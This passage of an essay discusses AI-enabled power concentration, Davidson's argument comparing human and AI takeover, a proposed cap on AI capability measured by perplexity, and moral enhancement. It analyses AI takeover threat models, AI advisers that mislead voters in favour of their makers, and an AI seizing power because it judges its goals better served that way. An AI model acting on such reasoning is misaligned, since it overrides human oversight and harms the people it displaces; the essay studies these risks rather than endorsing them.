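Disagreement within the group would also matter less, because a leader who needed fewer partners would have fewer people to fear. Elections might come too rarely to keep up with events. Voters could rely on AI advisers that favoured their makers. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story in which a US president tries to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. A council that depends on one of the companies warns of disaster, based on economic models. Most people's AI advisers agree, and the proposal is quietly abandoned.

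A strike like the one that defeated Kapp works because a government needs the strikers. If machines ran the power stations and the central bank, people would have no labour to withhold. A dictator's death might not bring change either. Stalin's successors were people who had feared him and could decide to do things differently, but a government run by AI could go on following a dead dictator's instructions.

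Of the limits on a small group's power, AI most directly threatens the need for other people's cooperation. To remove that need, AI only has to do people's jobs and obey orders, whereas eliminating foreign rivals requires a large and lasting lead. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might remain distributed. AI may be only slightly more persuasive than people, competitors may keep up with the leading company, and cheap systems may give ordinary people better advice than they have now. Voters, journalists and most powerful people would also have a strong interest in stopping anyone who tried to replace them, though they would have to notice in time.

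### Human takeover and AI takeover

Some people fear AI so much that they might accept a small group of humans seizing power to prevent an AI takeover. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson argues that this could be a bad trade. Davidson compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that does so for itself, and leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad.

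The argument starts with how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Selfishness and cruelty often helped our ancestors survive, and people still sometimes profit from them. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely than anyone can monitor a child. Davidson thought the systems of early 2025 were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

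But neither an average AI system nor an average person would be the one to take over. The people most willing to seize the world are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Some might enjoy cruelty or want revenge, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also make disastrous mistakes that a more capable AI would avoid, although a ruler who followed good AI advice would avoid them too.

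Selection could make the comparison worse for AI, because we know much less about what its values will be. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If any person or AI system scoring below −2 would seize power given the chance, that would include about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems. Those people would average −2.4 and those AI systems −3.6. The AI systems that took over would therefore have worse values than the people who did, even though the average AI system had better values than the average person.

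Davidson uses a similar picture but doubts that it is right. Whether someone seizes power may depend mostly on their respect for law and other people's freedom, and less on their ultimate goals. An AI system with excellent goals might take over because it expected to achieve them better that way. If a system's goals were unrelated to its willingness to take over, the AI systems that took over in this example would still average 1.

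One of the two main objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* from commenters on the forum LessWrong was that training often produces goals the developers didn't intend, and that these goals might make no sense to humans. Several commenters expected the problem to get worse as developers relied more on automated rewards for completing tasks. Davidson concedes in a note that such training may produce an AI that cares about finishing projects on schedule and would fill the future with things of little value to us.

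The other objection was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to go extinct, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people. Even a tyrant needs people to rule over. A terrible human regime might also improve one day, whereas extinction is permanent.

A critic replied that every conqueror has needed other people. If Hitler hadn't needed followers, he might have killed nearly everyone and replaced them with AI companions he liked better. The defender of human rule thought most people would still prefer human company. Neither had direct evidence, because nobody has ever held that much power.

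Davidson and 80,000 Hours both note that a dictator with nothing left to fear might persecute people less, since dictators often do so to protect their own position. A sadist or a fanatic would still have other reasons to persecute people.

The best argument for preferring human rule is that it could later change, but the AI that brought the ruler to power might prevent this by removing rivals and keeping death from ending the regime. A human takeover still looks safer to people who think extinction is the worst possible outcome, but it may not to those who fear permanent torture more. The comparison also assumes that either a human or an AI takeover will happen. A policy that made AI takeover less likely by giving a few people total control might mainly reduce the chance of avoiding both.

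### A cap on how far AI may exceed people

Developers can stop an AI system, retrain it or decide not to build the next one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

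On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and they want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman added that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". Because the limits are relative, making people more intelligent would allow more capable AI. If only a few people became more intelligent, the level of AI allowed would depend heavily on whether the limits were set relative to them or to everyone else.

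OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, then

*perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)*

A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so each company would agree not to go below a certain value until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

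Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But perplexity ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan argues that it therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Some reinforcement learning is the automated training that Davidson fears could give AI less humane goals, so a badly designed cap could make an AI takeover worse if one happened.

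Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap might slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

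Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards and its competitors don't wait, but it is too harsh if the required safeguards are demanding, because a company that couldn't meet them would have to stop.

Even a strict cap on how capable each AI system could be would not prevent a small group from misusing AI, because it would not limit how many copies someone ran or whom the copies obeyed. A million systems no cleverer than an ordinary soldier or clerk could replace the people who might have refused an order. OpenAI argues that commercial competition helps prevent concentrated power. Competition gives people a choice of systems, but it also gives companies a reason to spend less time on safety.

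### Checks on people

Most of what developers can do to AI would be a serious wrong if a government did it to people. Kurt Vonnegut's story *Harrison Bergeron* (1961) describes a country that enforces equality by making intelligent people wear earpieces whose noises interrupt their thoughts. A government may imprison someone for a crime but not for being clever, and Athenian ostracism, which exiled citizens by vote, is a poor model for dealing with gifted people. Refusing to license a method of enhancement is different, because it doesn't injure anyone who already exists. But it restricts parents' choices, so a government would still need to show that the danger was real.

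Dividing power restrains people without limiting their ability, and it works best when different groups hold the separate offices. If most judges, ministers and generals came from one cohort of enhanced people, they might not check one another, because they would have the same friends even if the constitution divided their powers. A rule that no single group may appoint all the holders of these offices would be more useful than a rule about intelligence.

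The same principle applies to control of AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules that stop any individual from commanding enough military AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law, checking it for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems with several institutions, including legislatures and auditors. It warns that some of these measures could backfire. For example, more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but could make it easier for officials.

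Term limits work poorly against groups. Mexican presidents could serve only one six-year term for most of the twentieth century, but a single party held the presidency for 71 years. When Vladimir Putin reached his limit as president in 2008, he became prime minister, then returned to the presidency four years later. Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) found that since 2000 about a third of presidents who reached the end of their final term had tried to stay longer. Most of the attempts that failed did so because many people resisted, rather than because a court stopped them. Term limits would be most useful against a group of enhanced officials if the officials' replacements came from outside the group.

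Transparency helps people notice a takeover while they can still prevent it. 80,000 Hours recommends that companies disclose what their AI can do and how they use it, and that governments protect employees who report wrongdoing. Even if outsiders couldn't follow a group's reasoning, they could check who gave orders to whom and where the money went.

### Wide access to enhancement

Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that the danger from enhancement depends heavily on who can get it. Ordinarily, a majority with shared moral standards restrains the few who violate them. If only a few people have access to a powerful technology, a minority that rejects those standards might capture it, or the people who have it might come to reject the standards. If everyone has access, the majority also gets better at solving problems, including how to restrain dangerous people.

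The argument is strong when the outcome depends on which side is more capable overall. Suppose 1% of people are dangerous. If a government enhances 1,000 people and chooses them badly, half might be dangerous. If it enhances ten million people at random, about 100,000 will be dangerous, but they will face 9.9 million others of similar ability.

Wide access is much less reassuring when one person can cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose every enhanced person could make a deadly virus and one in a million would release it. The chance of at least one release would be 0.1% among 1,000 enhanced people, but a release would be almost certain among ten million. Wide access would then have to bring much better defences, such as faster vaccine development or tighter control of laboratory materials.

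Timing is another difficulty, because the first enhanced people might be adults before most families could afford the technology. Parents who distrusted it might never use it. Public funding would reduce the difference in access but could not give the first cohort rivals of its own age. Majorities have treated minorities very badly, so a more capable majority is safer for everyone only if its standards are decent or other institutions restrain it.

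### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think intelligence should not increase without an improvement in character. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they observe that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Almost any driver could kill several people in a crowded street, but few of us ever get the chance to save that many. As knowledge grows, small groups and eventually individuals may be able to kill millions, and making people more intelligent would speed this up. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into moral enhancement, which means biological or other ways to make people more altruistic and just. In 2008 they suggested that safe and effective methods should be compulsory, like education.

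Benson-Tilsen draws a different conclusion from almost the same observation. A surgeon needs far more understanding than someone who just wants to cut a person open. Since good results generally require more ideas than bad results, extra intelligence should help people who want to do good more than people who want to do harm. Benson-Tilsen adds that better values also depend on understanding, which intelligence can improve. The disagreement is partly about whether good ideas or good motives are scarcer. Cancer research lacks ideas, but a person who already knows how to spread a disease and wants to do it is dangerous however many ideas everyone else has. Understanding also doesn't always change behaviour, as with the ethics professors who ate meat even though they thought it was wrong.

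The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people who can't choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. They also imagine a "God Machine" that lets people think as they like but changes their minds just before they commit a serious crime. They admit this would take away some freedom but argue that preventing murder could be worth it. Whoever controlled such a machine would have the kind of unchecked power that a small, very capable group might abuse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised a similar worry about moral enhancement in general, because some people would have to decide what counts as an improvement in others.

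Another problem is that nobody has a method that works. In 2005 researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people trust strangers with more money, but a larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin mainly makes people favour their own group, which could make a cohesive elite more dangerous.

A method of moral enhancement might also have to be implausibly effective. In the example of the virus, halving the share of people willing to release it would leave about five such people among ten million, and the chance of an attack would still be more than 99%. To bring that chance below 1%, the method would have to reduce the original number of such people about a thousandfold. Controlling the materials is probably easier. A modest improvement in character could be more valuable in a group that decides by majority vote.

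Persson and Savulescu's proposal would also have to reach the people who most need it. A ruthless leader has no reason to volunteer for the treatment and would not make it compulsory for members of their own government. Selecting embryos for kindness would not require adults to cooperate, but it would come too late for the danger from AI, because almost everyone who will be able to control advanced AI during the next twenty years has already been born.
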